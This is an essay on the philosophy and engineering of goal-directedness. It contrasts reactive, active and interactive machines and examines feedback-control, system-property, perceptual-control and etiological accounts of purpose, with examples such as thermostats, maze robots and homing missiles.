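# What makes a machine's outputs goal-directed rather than merely reactive

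## What separates reactive, active and interactive machines?

As most people use the phrase, a machine is goal-directed when it produces its outputs in order to bring something about, and merely reactive when its outputs are only responses to its inputs. Engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what this difference is, and knowing everything about a machine's parts does not settle the question. An electrician who understands every component of a thermostat can still wonder whether a warm room is the thermostat's goal or only the householder's.

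Four machines show the range of cases. An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat". An alarm clock rings at seven in the morning. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A small robot moves through a maze, square by square, until it reaches the exit. Hardly anyone says the classifier has a goal, while onlookers readily describe the robot as trying to get out, and people disagree about the thermostat.

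*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. It defined an output as any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and an input as any outside event that modifies the object. A machine's environment is the surroundings that supply its inputs and receive its outputs. A policy is the rule by which a machine maps its situation to an output. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on if the room is too cold and off otherwise.

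"Function", "goal" and "content" are harder to define. A thing's function is what it is there to do, and it keeps that function even when it fails. A broken alarm clock is still for waking people. A goal is a state of affairs that a goal-directed system's outputs work towards. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* points out that this explanation is circular, because it explains goals through goal-directed systems, which have no settled formal definition either. The content of an internal state is what the state represents, which determines what would make it correct or mistaken. When a photograph of a fox puts the classifier into its "cat" state, that state is mistaken if its content is *cat*, but not if its content is *furry animal with pointed ears*.

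### Three kinds of machine

Let time run in steps, and write x for the input, y for the output and m for the machine's internal state. In a reactive machine the present input and the fixed design settle the output:

yₜ = f(xₜ)

The rule f never changes, so the classifier gives the same photograph the same label every time, whatever it has processed in between. *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge's textbook chapter on software that acts in an environment, defines a "purely reactive agent" in the same way, as one that maps the present state of the environment straight to an action, as a thermostat does. Wooldridge contrasts this with a more general agent that maps the whole sequence of states so far to an action. Every purely reactive agent has an equivalent general agent, because a rule can ignore all but the last state in a sequence, but a general agent usually has no purely reactive equivalent.

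An active machine starts some of its outputs from an internal state that changes by itself, with no outside trigger:

yₜ = h(xₜ, mₜ)  and  mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, xₜ)

where g goes on altering m even while x stays the same. In the alarm clock, m is the position of the hands. To find out whether a machine is active, hold its input constant and wait. The output of a reactive machine will stay as it is for ever, whereas the clock will ring at seven inside a dark and silent box. An internal state is not enough on its own. A vending machine adds up the coins it has received, so its response to the next coin depends on the past, but between coins it does nothing. It has a memory, which rules it out as a reactive machine, and it is not active either.

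An interactive machine has outputs that change its own later inputs, to which it responds in turn. Here the definition needs a term for the state of the environment, s:

sₜ₊₁ = e(sₜ, yₜ)  and  xₜ₊₁ = o(sₜ₊₁)

The rule e specifies how the environment changes after an output, and o specifies which part of the environment the sensors detect. The machine is interactive if a different output now would lead to a different input later, and that input would lead to a different response. Wooldridge lets e return a set of possible next states instead of a single one, because the same action can have different results. For example, switching on the heating may leave the room cold if the door is open.

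"Reactive" and "active" describe the machine itself, so an engineer can check them by testing the machine alone. "Interactive" describes the machine together with its surroundings. If someone moves a thermostat's sensor into the flat next door, its policy stays the same, but the thermostat is no longer interactive because the heating no longer affects the readings. A thermostat can therefore be both reactive and interactive. Beer (1995) built a general framework on this idea in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*. He modelled the agent and its environment as two coupled systems, each with its own laws of change and each influencing the other, and attributed the agent's behaviour to both systems together.

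| Machine | Reactive | Active | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | yes | no | no |
| Alarm clock | no | yes | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| Maze robot whose sensors show its exact position | yes | no | yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner that starts on its own timer | no | yes | yes |

How a machine is classified depends on where one draws its boundary. Many thermostats switch the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21 to avoid flickering, so at 20 degrees the output depends on whether the heating is already running. If the thermostat stores that fact, it has one bit of memory and is not strictly reactive. If the heater is treated as part of the environment and its state as a second input, the thermostat is reactive. Similarly, an alarm program that reads the time from a separate clock chip is reactive, while the phone that contains both is active.

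An electronic logic gate's output depends only on its present inputs, apart from a tiny delay. But two suitable gates can store a bit if each one's output feeds the other. If three inverters (gates that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1) are connected in a ring, the signal flips back and forth with no external input. Components that only react can therefore form an active machine when they act on one another.

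### The classification of 1943

"Reactive", "active" and "interactive" are not a standard set of categories, and the oldest scheme in the field uses different ones. It grew out of work done during the Second World War. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to estimate where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Rosenblueth, they then proposed classifying the behaviour of anything, animal or machine, by how its outputs relate to its inputs, ignoring its internal structure. The scheme sorts behaviour through a series of two-way divisions.

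The 1943 classification first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if it is not. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which steers with some skill but uses energy that remains outside it. "Active" in this sense has little to do with initiative. An image classifier that runs on mains current is active because the photograph does not supply the energy for the label, but it is also reactive by the definition above.

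The authors then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague and relied on examples. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any particular final condition. A gun can be fired at a target or at random, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has its purpose built in. The examples distinguish between what people want from a device and what the device itself homes in on, which the word "purpose" easily blurs. They do not settle every case. An alarm clock rings at a fixed time each day,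 and a reader could insist that this is a definite correlation in time with another event.

The next distinction is whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way. A torpedo corrects its course as it travels. A snake striking at a frog probably does not, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain to the muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour with feedback. They also equated teleology with control by negative feedback, which is a further claim beyond the classification. Finally, feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Prediction also has different orders. The cat extrapolates one path, someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, and shooting with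 a bow or a sling requires higher-order prediction.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" presents its scheme as one possible way to classify behaviour. Each division singles out one interesting feature and leaves an "amorphous remainder", and the paper notes that behaviour could just as well be divided into linear and non-linear. The scheme is also incomplete as an account of interaction, because it includes feedback only in purposeful behaviour, as the correction of an error. The paper mentions the wider engineering sense of feedback, in which some of a machine's output returns as input, but sets it aside. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker is interactive by the definition above, because each sound it transmits comes back as a louder one until the system howls. Nothing in the howl suggests a goal, so interaction alone cannot make an output goal-directed.

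### What other authors mean by "reactive"

Later writers kept many of the 1943 distinctions but used the terms differently. In *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, De Florio (2014) calls systems governed by feedback "reactive" and predictive ones "proactive". By his definition, a homing torpedo that does not predict is a clear example of a reactive system, although a target-seeking torpedo was the original example of a machine with a purpose of its own.

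In software engineering, "reactive" can describe a desirable property. *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, by Franklin and Graesser, quotes a 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that requires an agent to have autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Reactivity there means that the agent perceives its environment and responds in good time when it changes. An agent with a long memory can be reactive in this sense, whereas Wooldridge's "purely reactive" agent has no history. Pro-activeness means that the agent takes the initiative in goal-directed behaviour. Wooldridge thinks that either property is easy to build alone. He counts even an ordinary procedure as goal-directed, since it rests on certain assumptions and has an intended result. But the assumptions can fail while the procedure is running. A program that never checks them will continue with a plan that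 can't work, while one that responds to everything will never finish anything, and he regards the right balance as an open problem. The procedure's goal here is what its programmer intends it to achieve, so the example does little to show that programs have goals themselves.

Franklin and Graesser note another use of "reactive", for systems that act without consulting an internal model. Their own definition of an autonomous agent allows such systems but requires interaction. The agent must sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and "so as to effect what it senses in the future". A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because its payments would not normally affect what it reads in later and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. The words "so as to" are ambiguous. A few lines earlier, Franklin and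 Graesser require only that an agent's actions *may* affect its later sensing, which is a causal loop that anybody can verify. "So as to" suggests that the agent acts for the sake of that effect, which is a much stronger claim to make about a thermostat.

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman treats "deliberative" as the opposite of "reactive". Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, describes minds as stacks of up to three layers that work at the same time. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to triggering conditions. Deliberative ones do "what if" reasoning, in which they consider possible futures and form plans. A third layer monitors and redirects the others. He suggests that insects may have only the reactive layer. But in his account reactive mechanisms ultimately implement all the layers, much as logic gates without memory can form a device that has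 memory, so a deliberative system is also reactive at a lower level. A reactive layer can also have memory, since its triggers and actions can both be internal. The term is used just as loosely in robotics, where people call Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s reactive even though some of their modules had internal states.

Two other classifications use similar terms. Surveys of agent design sometimes divide agents into reactive, deliberative and interacting ones, where "interacting" means negotiating or coordinating with other agents. *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI* (Schreiber, 2024) cites the sociologist Werner Rammert, who distinguishes five degrees of machine agency: passive, semi-active, reactive, pro-active and co-operative. "Reactive" ranks above "semi-active" on this scale, so it can hardly mean the lowest form of machine behaviour. Schreiber prefers to distinguish operational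 autonomy, the ability to carry out predefined tasks without outside control, from behavioural autonomy, the ability to steer one's own behaviour by internal states or self-imposed goals. The alarm clock has operational autonomy, but being active does not give it behavioural autonomy.

Magarshak (2026), in *Context*, calls a conversational agent reactive if it "emits output only in response to user messages", and proactive if certain background events can also trigger output, such as a finished job, a vote that reaches its threshold or the passing of time. Magarshak, whose company makes the software the paper describes, uses the contrast to argue that proactive agents finish shared tasks in fewer turns. The definition concerns the timing of outputs and ignores what determines them. A program that posts a notice whenever the tenth vote comes in therefore counts as proactive, though it only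 applies a fixed rule to its input, the vote count. A chatbot that draws on an hour of earlier conversation counts as reactive, though it meets the definition yₜ = f(xₜ) only if the whole transcript is treated as the present input. The passing of time is the only one of Magarshak's background events that makes a machine active in the sense used here, and then only if the timer is part of the machine.

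### Two senses of "merely reactive"

Usage varies, but confusing two meanings of "merely reactive" matters more than the choice of words. Someone who calls a machine merely reactive may mean that it responds to the present input without remembering what came before or working out what will come after. Or they may mean that the effects of the machine's outputs do not explain why it produces them. An output is instrumental if the machine produces it because of what it makes possible or likely later.

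How directly a machine responds is easily confused with what its response is for. Marvin Minsky describes both in *Difference-Engines*, a short chapter of his book *The Society of Mind*. He writes that a goal-driven system does not seem to respond directly to what it meets, and that it treats what it finds as things to exploit, avoid or ignore, as though it were concerned with something that does not exist yet. Only the first part of that description is about directness; the rest is about purpose. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* shows a similar link in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Nearly every work it covers from that field connects goal-directedness with far-sightedness, the timescale over which a system considers the impact of its actions.

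The maze robot shows that the two can come apart. Suppose that the maze has seven squares in two parallel corridors. The lower corridor runs A, B, C, D. The upper one runs E, F, G, with E above B, F above C and G above D, and G is the exit. A wall separates the corridors except for one opening, between B and E. The robot's sensors show which square it is on, and its whole policy is a table:

| Present square | Steps to the exit | Move |
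|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | to C |
| C | 4 | to B |
| A | 4 | to B |
| B | 3 | to E |
| E | 2 | to F |
| F | 1 | to G |
| G | 0 | stop |

The robot needs only the left and right columns. It keeps no record of its journey and computes nothing about the future. On square D, only a wall separates it from the exit, and it moves away to take the long way round. Each move leads from a square numbered n to one numbered n − 1, so the robot gets out in exactly n steps. The numbers of neighbouring squares never differ by more than one, so no route from there can be shorter, and remembering its earlier steps would not help the robot get out sooner.

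The result holds well beyond small mazes. Write J(s) for the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from state s onwards, on average. Then

J(s) = the minimum, over the available actions a, of [ cost of a in s + average of J(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows. The right-hand side mentions the present state and no earlier one. Two different histories that end in the same state therefore have the same best continuation, and a rule that maps each state directly to an action can be optimal.

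The argument holds only if the next state depends on nothing but the present state and the action. Penalties must also add up step by step, and the task must not change in ways the state leaves out. If the exit closes after ten steps, for example, the state must include the number of steps remaining. Most importantly, the input must reveal the whole state. Wooldridge calls an environment accessible if the agent can obtain complete, accurate and up-to-date information about it, and he considers the everyday physical world inaccessible.

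A robot that detects only the walls next to it cannot distinguish between two T-junctions that look the same. If the shortest route through a maze goes left at the first and right at the second, a fixed rule without memory will miss it, because the rule gives the same answer at both. One bit of memory, recording whether the robot has already passed a junction, would be enough to find the route. The memoryless robot can still reach the exit if its rule is to turn left where it can, otherwise go straight on, otherwise turn right, and turn round at a dead end. At the second junction, it goes left into the dead end and comes back. It now meets the junction from the side, with no opening on its left, so it goes straight on to the exit. The direction the robot faces serves as a memory, although it is a physical fact about the robot's body in the maze rather than a record stored in its rule.

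Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo's *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?* (2005) reported a similar result in simulation. A simple model agent with a reactive controller managed two tasks that seem to an outside observer to require internal states: turning towards an object by sight when its sensory inputs could be inverted, and telling objects apart. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo attributed this success to the agent's recent history of interaction with its surroundings, and concluded that one cannot predict an embodied agent's behaviour from the properties of its controller alone. Knowing that a machine has no memory is therefore less informative about its behaviour than it might seem.

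A machine can be reactive whether or not the effects of its outputs explain why it produces them. An engineer may have written the table for the seven squares by working out the distances and entering, for each square, the move that shortens the way to the exit. Roboticists do this on a larger scale when they run a planner in advance for every possible situation and store the answers. The planning is then finished before the robot is switched on. The entry for square D reads "to C" because going to C leads to the exit, and the engineer would have written different entries if the exit had been elsewhere. But someone could also have filled in the table by choosing a neighbouring square at random for each square. There are three possible moves from B, two each from C, E and F, and one each from A and D, so one random table in twenty-four matches the engineer's. A robot with that table takes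 the same route at the same speed. Both robots are reactive machines with optimal policies, but only the engineer's entries were chosen because they lead to the exit.

Conversely, a machine can be active without being goal-directed, as a dripping tap shows. Water seeps in at a steady rate, and the hanging drop grows until its weight tears it off and another begins to form. The tap is active by the definition above because, under a constant input, each output starts from an internal state that changes by itself. The size of the drop even carries a trace of the past. But the tap's outputs are not goal-directed, because the drip's effect on the sink does not explain why it happens.

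## Is correcting errors by feedback enough for having a goal?

A thermostat, unlike a dripping tap, measures how far the room is from a set temperature and adjusts the heating in response. Adjusting outputs to reduce the gap between a measured state and a set value is called feedback control. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purpose is simply feedback control, in animals as well as machines. They argued that a system can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct its behaviour at some point.

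The feedback must be negative, which means that the returning signal opposes the error instead of adding to it. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces such devices to a water clock that Ktesibios designed in Alexandria in the third century BC, and explains the principle with a toilet cistern. When the water level falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float, which closes the valve again, so the water level and the float's position affect each other.

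The thesis appealed to people partly because it made purpose respectable. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had been discredited mainly because people believed it required a cause that comes after its effect. But in a cistern, every cause comes before its effect. The thesis also seemed to fit human action. They wrote that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the drinking, not a particular sequence of muscle contractions.

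### A thermostat and a ball

Suppose that a thermostat controls a heater whose output can vary smoothly, in a room that loses no heat. The room starts 10 degrees below the set temperature. Each minute the thermostat measures the gap, g, and the heater supplies enough heat to close 30% of it:

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ − 0.3gₜ = 0.7gₜ

The gap is 10 degrees at the start, then 7, 4.9 and 3.4. After nine minutes it is less than half a degree.

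Now put a ball in a shallow bowl of thick syrup, 10 centimetres from the lowest point, and let go. Near the bottom of such a bowl, the pull towards the middle is proportional to the distance, x, and in thick syrup the ball's speed is proportional to the pull. So

dx/dt = −rx  and therefore  x = 10e⁻ʳᵗ

where r depends on the shape of the bowl, the weight of the ball and the thickness of the syrup. If r is 0.357 per minute, then e⁻ʳ is 0.7, and the ball is 10 centimetres from the bottom at the start, then 7, 4.9 and 3.4. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone which series came from the thermostat. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the ball has the goal of reaching the bottom.

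The 1943 classification can exclude the ball because it counts behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it, and here the energy came from whoever lifted the ball. But the classification allows an object to store energy and use it later. If a stretched spring pulls a ball through a trough of syrup, the motion runs on energy stored in the spring, so the ball and spring together are active in the 1943 sense. With a suitable spring they produce the same series, and they seem to have no more of a goal than the ball in the bowl.

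We can better distinguish the thermostat from the ball in a bowl by looking at their internal structure. The thermostat has a sensor, a set value and a part that compares the sensor's reading with that value, whereas nothing in the bowl measures the ball's distance from the bottom. But Rosenblueth and colleagues could not use this difference, because their method was to classify behaviour without considering internal structure.

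### Taylor's objections

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that a static object would then be "behaving" whenever things moved around it. He also noted that their definition of a goal relied on the word "correlation", which they had used only once and never defined. He assumed they meant only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, the ball has a goal after all, because it comes to rest in a definite spatial relationship with the bowl. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree also has a goal.

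Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He denied that the thesis was new, since the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical view in 1917, with the thermostat among his examples. Perry's own *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* proposed a stricter definition, in which an agent acts with purpose when it performs an action because the action agrees with what it expects. It is unclear whether a thermostat meets this definition, because having a set value may not amount to expecting anything.

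In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being was driving or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it. They also argued against the idea that a machine's purpose is just its designer's, using the example of a weapon that might seek out and kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

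The weapon does show that a machine can home in on something nobody wanted it to. But its designer would call this a fault, and the feedback thesis has trouble explaining faults. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too low, so the room settles at 25 degrees when the dial is set to 20. If the goal is whatever state the behaviour tends towards, the thermostat's goal is 25 degrees and it is working perfectly. To say that it is failing, we have to take the goal from something else, such as the dial setting, and then explain why that setting determines the goal.

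The car example is harder to answer, because the two cars might follow the same path. In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that Rosenblueth and Wiener had clarified their position and were right to criticise him for not offering his own. He then explained purpose through desire and belief. He used both words broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. On this view, the driver has a purpose because he wants to hit the man and believes that steering towards him will do it. That may be right about drivers, but it does not help much with the guided car. Wanting something is already a way of having a goal, so one would still need to know what in a machine could count as wanting.

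### Persistence, plasticity and independent parts

Other writers kept the hope of explaining goals by how a system works, but asked for more than a shrinking error. The best-known accounts came from Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses them together as "system-property" theories, because they make goal-directedness a matter of how a system is organised now, whatever its past and whatever its designer intended. Two conditions are central to them:

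- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes.
- It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A homing missile meets both conditions. It can hit the same aircraft from many launch positions, and if the aircraft turns, the missile's fins turn the missile too. The thermostat also meets both, but so does the ball, which rolls to the bottom from any side and comes back when someone pushes it. If an open window cools the room by one degree a minute, the thermostat's gap stops shrinking at about 3.3 degrees, because 30% of that is one degree. A steady current of the right strength in the syrup will likewise hold the ball 3.3 centimetres from the bottom, so the ball compensates as well as the thermostat does.

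A pendulum that comes to rest, like a marble in a bowl, is plastic and persistent with respect to its resting state, and so is nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel recognised that if all such processes counted as goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything. So he also required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, each can have any value regardless of the others. Bedau tries several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each.

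If the condition only requires that at least two independent variables govern the system, it excludes an ideal marble or pendulum. But it includes a pendulum whose bob hangs on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, and most real pendulums are affected by something similar. If the condition requires two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob above a magnet meets it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude a standard biological example, the regulation of water in the blood of mammals. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, which together keep the blood at about 90% water. Each responds only to the concentration in the blood, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

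Another reading concerns the independence of disturbances and corrections. In a working goal-directed system they can't be wholly independent, because the corrections have to match the disturbances. Nagel therefore later asked whether they would be independent apart from the match that the system itself brings about. His example was James Watt's steam engine governor, in which two spinning weights fly outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the weights. Speed and position matched because of how someone had connected the parts, and no law of nature requires them to match.

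The thermostat passes this test because, once the wire between the sensor and the heater is cut, any room temperature can occur with any heater output. The missile passes too, since with the seeker disconnected from the fins, any bearing of the aircraft can occur with any fin angle. Bedau replies that the marble also passes. Shattering the bowl or slicing off its sides leaves nothing to balance a push on the marble, so that balance also depended on the system's structure.

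This reply is too quick, because unhitching a governor leaves the speed and the weights free to vary separately, whereas breaking the bowl removes the restoring force altogether. A system with a separate link from measurement to correction does seem to differ from one without it. But such a link can arise by accident. Suppose a fallen log, jammed at one end, lies across the outlet of a pool. When the pool rises, the log floats up and lets water out underneath, and when the pool falls, the log settles and closes the gap. The log works like the float in a cistern, and if someone lifts it out, its position and the water level can vary separately. A system-property theorist can accept that the log and pool have a goal, since these theories allow goal-directed systems to arise by accident. Readers who found it absurd to credit the ball with a goal may find it about as absurd here.

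| Condition | Ball in syrup | Thermostat | Homing missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the same end from different starting points | yes | yes | yes |
| Compensates for disturbances, within limits | yes | yes | yes |
| At least two independent variables govern it | if, say, the bowl rocks | yes | yes |
| Error and correction vary freely once someone disconnects the parts | disputed | yes | yes |

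Making the causal connections more complicated does not give a system a goal either. Bedau describes linked pendulums hanging from a balloon, with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Even with these connections, the system is still only a set of pendulums.

Bedau thinks the missing condition is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, while a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl is normally good for nothing. If an animal had an organ of balance that worked like a marble in a bowl, the same motion would be part of a goal-directed system, because the animal would benefit. This explains why the log seems a poor candidate for having a goal. For machines, though, it is unclear whose goal is involved. A warm room benefits the householder, but a thermostat is not obviously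 better off in one. Bedau counts steam engines with governors as goal-directed because they benefit the people who use them. That may show that the engine and its users together have a goal, but it doesn't show that the engine has one by itself.

### Missing targets and too many descriptions

Many goal-directed activities fail, and some could never have succeeded. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots so badly that each correction is larger than the last. The thermostat equation can produce the same pattern if each correction is 220% of the gap. Each new gap is then −1.2 times the old one, so a gap of 10 becomes −12, then 14.4, then −17.3. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum. When these patients bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the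 water spills.

Their own definition fits this example badly. They explained that feedback with too little damping becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. If teleological behaviour is behaviour under negative feedback, the machine stops being teleological when it begins to swing out of control, yet they described it as missing its goal.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a related objection, the problem of the missing target. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole with no mouse inside. No signal from a mouse guides the cat, and it cannot reach any correlation with a mouse that does not exist. An account like Braithwaite's identifies a goal by the different routes that lead to it, but no causal chain leads from this crouching to a catch. Yet the cat might still be waiting for a mouse, just as someone who searches the house for a ring that has already melted in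 a fire is still looking for the ring.

If the account drops the requirement of success, it faces a different problem. The crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse, but also with waiting for a bird, and Scheffler saw no way to use these theories to decide between them. Even successful behaviour fits many descriptions. When a thermostat works, the room reaches 20 degrees, the sensor reaches 20 degrees and the heater's output drops. A missile that hits an aircraft has also reached a hot object and kept a bright spot in the middle of its detector. All these descriptions may be true, and reaching the end state does not show which one describes the goal.

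One reply is that the cat's goal was to catch a mouse because it would have chased one if one had come out. Sommerhoff had already framed his account in terms of other possible circumstances, and Tugby thinks this is the best option for anyone who wants to explain goals without assuming them, though he shows that it is hard to get right. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then have gone for the salmon, even though it had been waiting for a mouse. One can require the cat's state of mind to stay the same for long enough, but outside conditions can still interfere. A bird of prey may hunt to kill and yet only ever wound its prey, because the prey's shadows disorientate it. Adding "if no obstacle gets in the way" requires either an endless list of obstacles or a definition of an obstacle as anything that stops the cat from succeeding,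 which reduces the claim to saying that the cat would succeed unless something stopped it. Scheffler also pointed out that the cat would have gone for a bowl of cream, so the fact that it would have chased a mouse doesn't show that a mouse was its goal.

An engineer can test what guides a heat-seeking missile by releasing a flare beside the aircraft and seeing which one the missile follows. If it follows the flare, "reach the hottest thing in view" describes what guides it better than "reach the aircraft" does. Such tests can show what the missile would follow, but they do not settle whether the flare was its target or whether the missile followed it by mistake.

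Another reply is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. The representation can exist even when the goal does not, which deals with the case of the absent mouse. Tugby objects that he finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have such representations. He suggests taking seriously the possibility that goal-directedness is a real property that cannot be reduced to anything else, perhaps a kind of power, as some philosophers now think fragility is. That would explain why people keep finding counterexamples, but it would not give an engineer a new way to decide whether the log has the property.

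### Controlling an input

Perceptual control theory offers a more practical reply. William Powers began to develop it in the 1950s by applying engineers' control theory to living things. People usually say that a control system controls its output, but Powers argued that it controls its *input*, and varies its output as the means. A car's cruise control measures only speed. It does not measure the wind or the slope of the road, and the engine's power goes up and down as much as necessary to keep the measured speed near the set value. In symbols, the system computes an error

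e = r − p

where p is the measured input and r is the set value, and its output depends on e.

The theory includes a test for whether a system controls a particular variable. An experimenter gently disturbs the variable and checks whether the system's actions cancel the effect that the disturbance would otherwise have had. If the experimenter holds a candle near a thermostat's sensor, the heating goes down and the room gets cold, while the sensor stays close to 20 degrees. So the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and controls the room's temperature only as long as the two rise and fall together. Similarly, a missile that follows a flare is keeping a bright spot in the middle of its detector. Such experiments can rule out many of the competing descriptions of what a system controls.

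The theory also allows for a missing target, because r exists inside the system whether or not anything outside ever matches it. Researchers can read r from a thermostat's dial, but in animals they can seldom observe it directly, so they infer it from the level at which the animal holds the input. A cat that never sees a mouse is not holding its input at any such level, so researchers would need evidence from occasions when a mouse did appear.

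The test does not exclude the ball so easily. We must first decide which part of the set-up is the suspected controller, then work out what the disturbance would have done without it. If the suspect is the bowl, the comparison is with a ball on a flat plate. A steady current would carry that ball further and further away, so the bowl's curve does oppose the disturbance. To exclude the ball, the test must also require a sensor and a set value, which again means looking inside the system. Treating the controlled input as the goal creates another problem. The thermostat beside the candle senses almost exactly the temperature it is set to, even though the house is freezing. Similarly, people who want their children to be safe do not want convincing fake photographs of them looking safe.

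The theory can describe regulation very accurately. In one standard task, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target that moves unpredictably. A simulation that does little more than repeatedly subtract, multiply the error and move the cursor, with a short delay, reproduces the person's movements to within about 4% of their range. But the person follows the target because the experimenter told them to. The simulation's set value matches those instructions, and its equations do not explain why anyone would follow them.

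Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes this limit in a discussion of AI assistants. He writes that once a target is active, feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour in relation to that target, but does not by itself explain how one of several possible targets comes to matter, or whether the right response is to act, ask or wait. His example is an assistant that receives an urgent warning from work, messages about a school event and a health alert almost at once. It could be excellent at each task and still need something to determine which one comes first. Ferreira works for a company, Wyrde AI, and the paper is purely theoretical, but this point does not depend on experiments.

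Perceptual control theory partly explains where a feedback loop's set value comes from. It proposes a hierarchy in which the errors of higher loops help to fix the set values of lower ones. In a heating system, for example, a second controller could lower the thermostat's set value whenever the household's fuel costs rise above a limit. That would explain why the thermostat is set to 17 degrees today, but the cost limit is itself a set value, and the loop at the top of the hierarchy will have a set value that no higher loop supplies.

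Choosing between targets is also different from having a target of one's own. A thermostat will keep the room at 20 if the householder turns the dial to 20, and just as reliably at 12 if a cat knocks the dial there. The feedback loop is the same in both cases, so if either temperature is the thermostat's own goal, something besides the loop must make it so, perhaps how the dial came to be set there.

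## Must a goal-directed output be produced for its later effects?

Perhaps the householder tried several settings and left the dial at 20 because the family was comfortable at that temperature. The setting would then be there because of what it does. In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright built an analysis of goals on this kind of explanation. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, gives his formula, by which a system S does B for the sake of a result G if and only if:

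- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998) attributes the same account to Charles Taylor, who published it in 1964. (Richard Taylor, the critic of the feedback thesis, was a different philosopher.)

The ball in the syrup meets only the first condition. Rolling inwards tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, but it rolls because of its weight and the slope. The two maze robots have identical tables, but only the engineer's robot meets the second condition, since only its entries are there because they lead to the exit.

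The second condition can seem to require a cause that comes after its effect, since the exit is still in the future when the robot moves. A common answer is to appeal to past effects instead. A rat presses a lever today because earlier presses brought food. Philosophers say that something has a consequence etiology if it exists or persists because of the effects of earlier instances of it. Hearts have one too, since they exist today partly because the pumping of earlier hearts kept animals alive long enough to breed. On Wright's parallel formula for functions, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z.

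Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who comes to repair the hose, so the leak persists. The leak poisons people and is still there because it poisons them, so Wright's formula makes poisoning people the leak's function. Wright's formula for goals fails too. Giving off gas tends to prevent repairs, and the hose keeps giving off gas because that prevents repairs, but nobody thinks the hose is trying to protect its leak.

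The discussion note *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* argues that Wright's analysis also fits deliberate action badly, because intentional human action does not have a consequence etiology. Someone trying a new route to work, for example, takes it because she believes it will be quicker, though she has never gone that way before and may be wrong. The note also objects that the analysis cannot handle some behaviour aimed at impossible goals. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Nothing they drew tended to bring this about, because it cannot be done.

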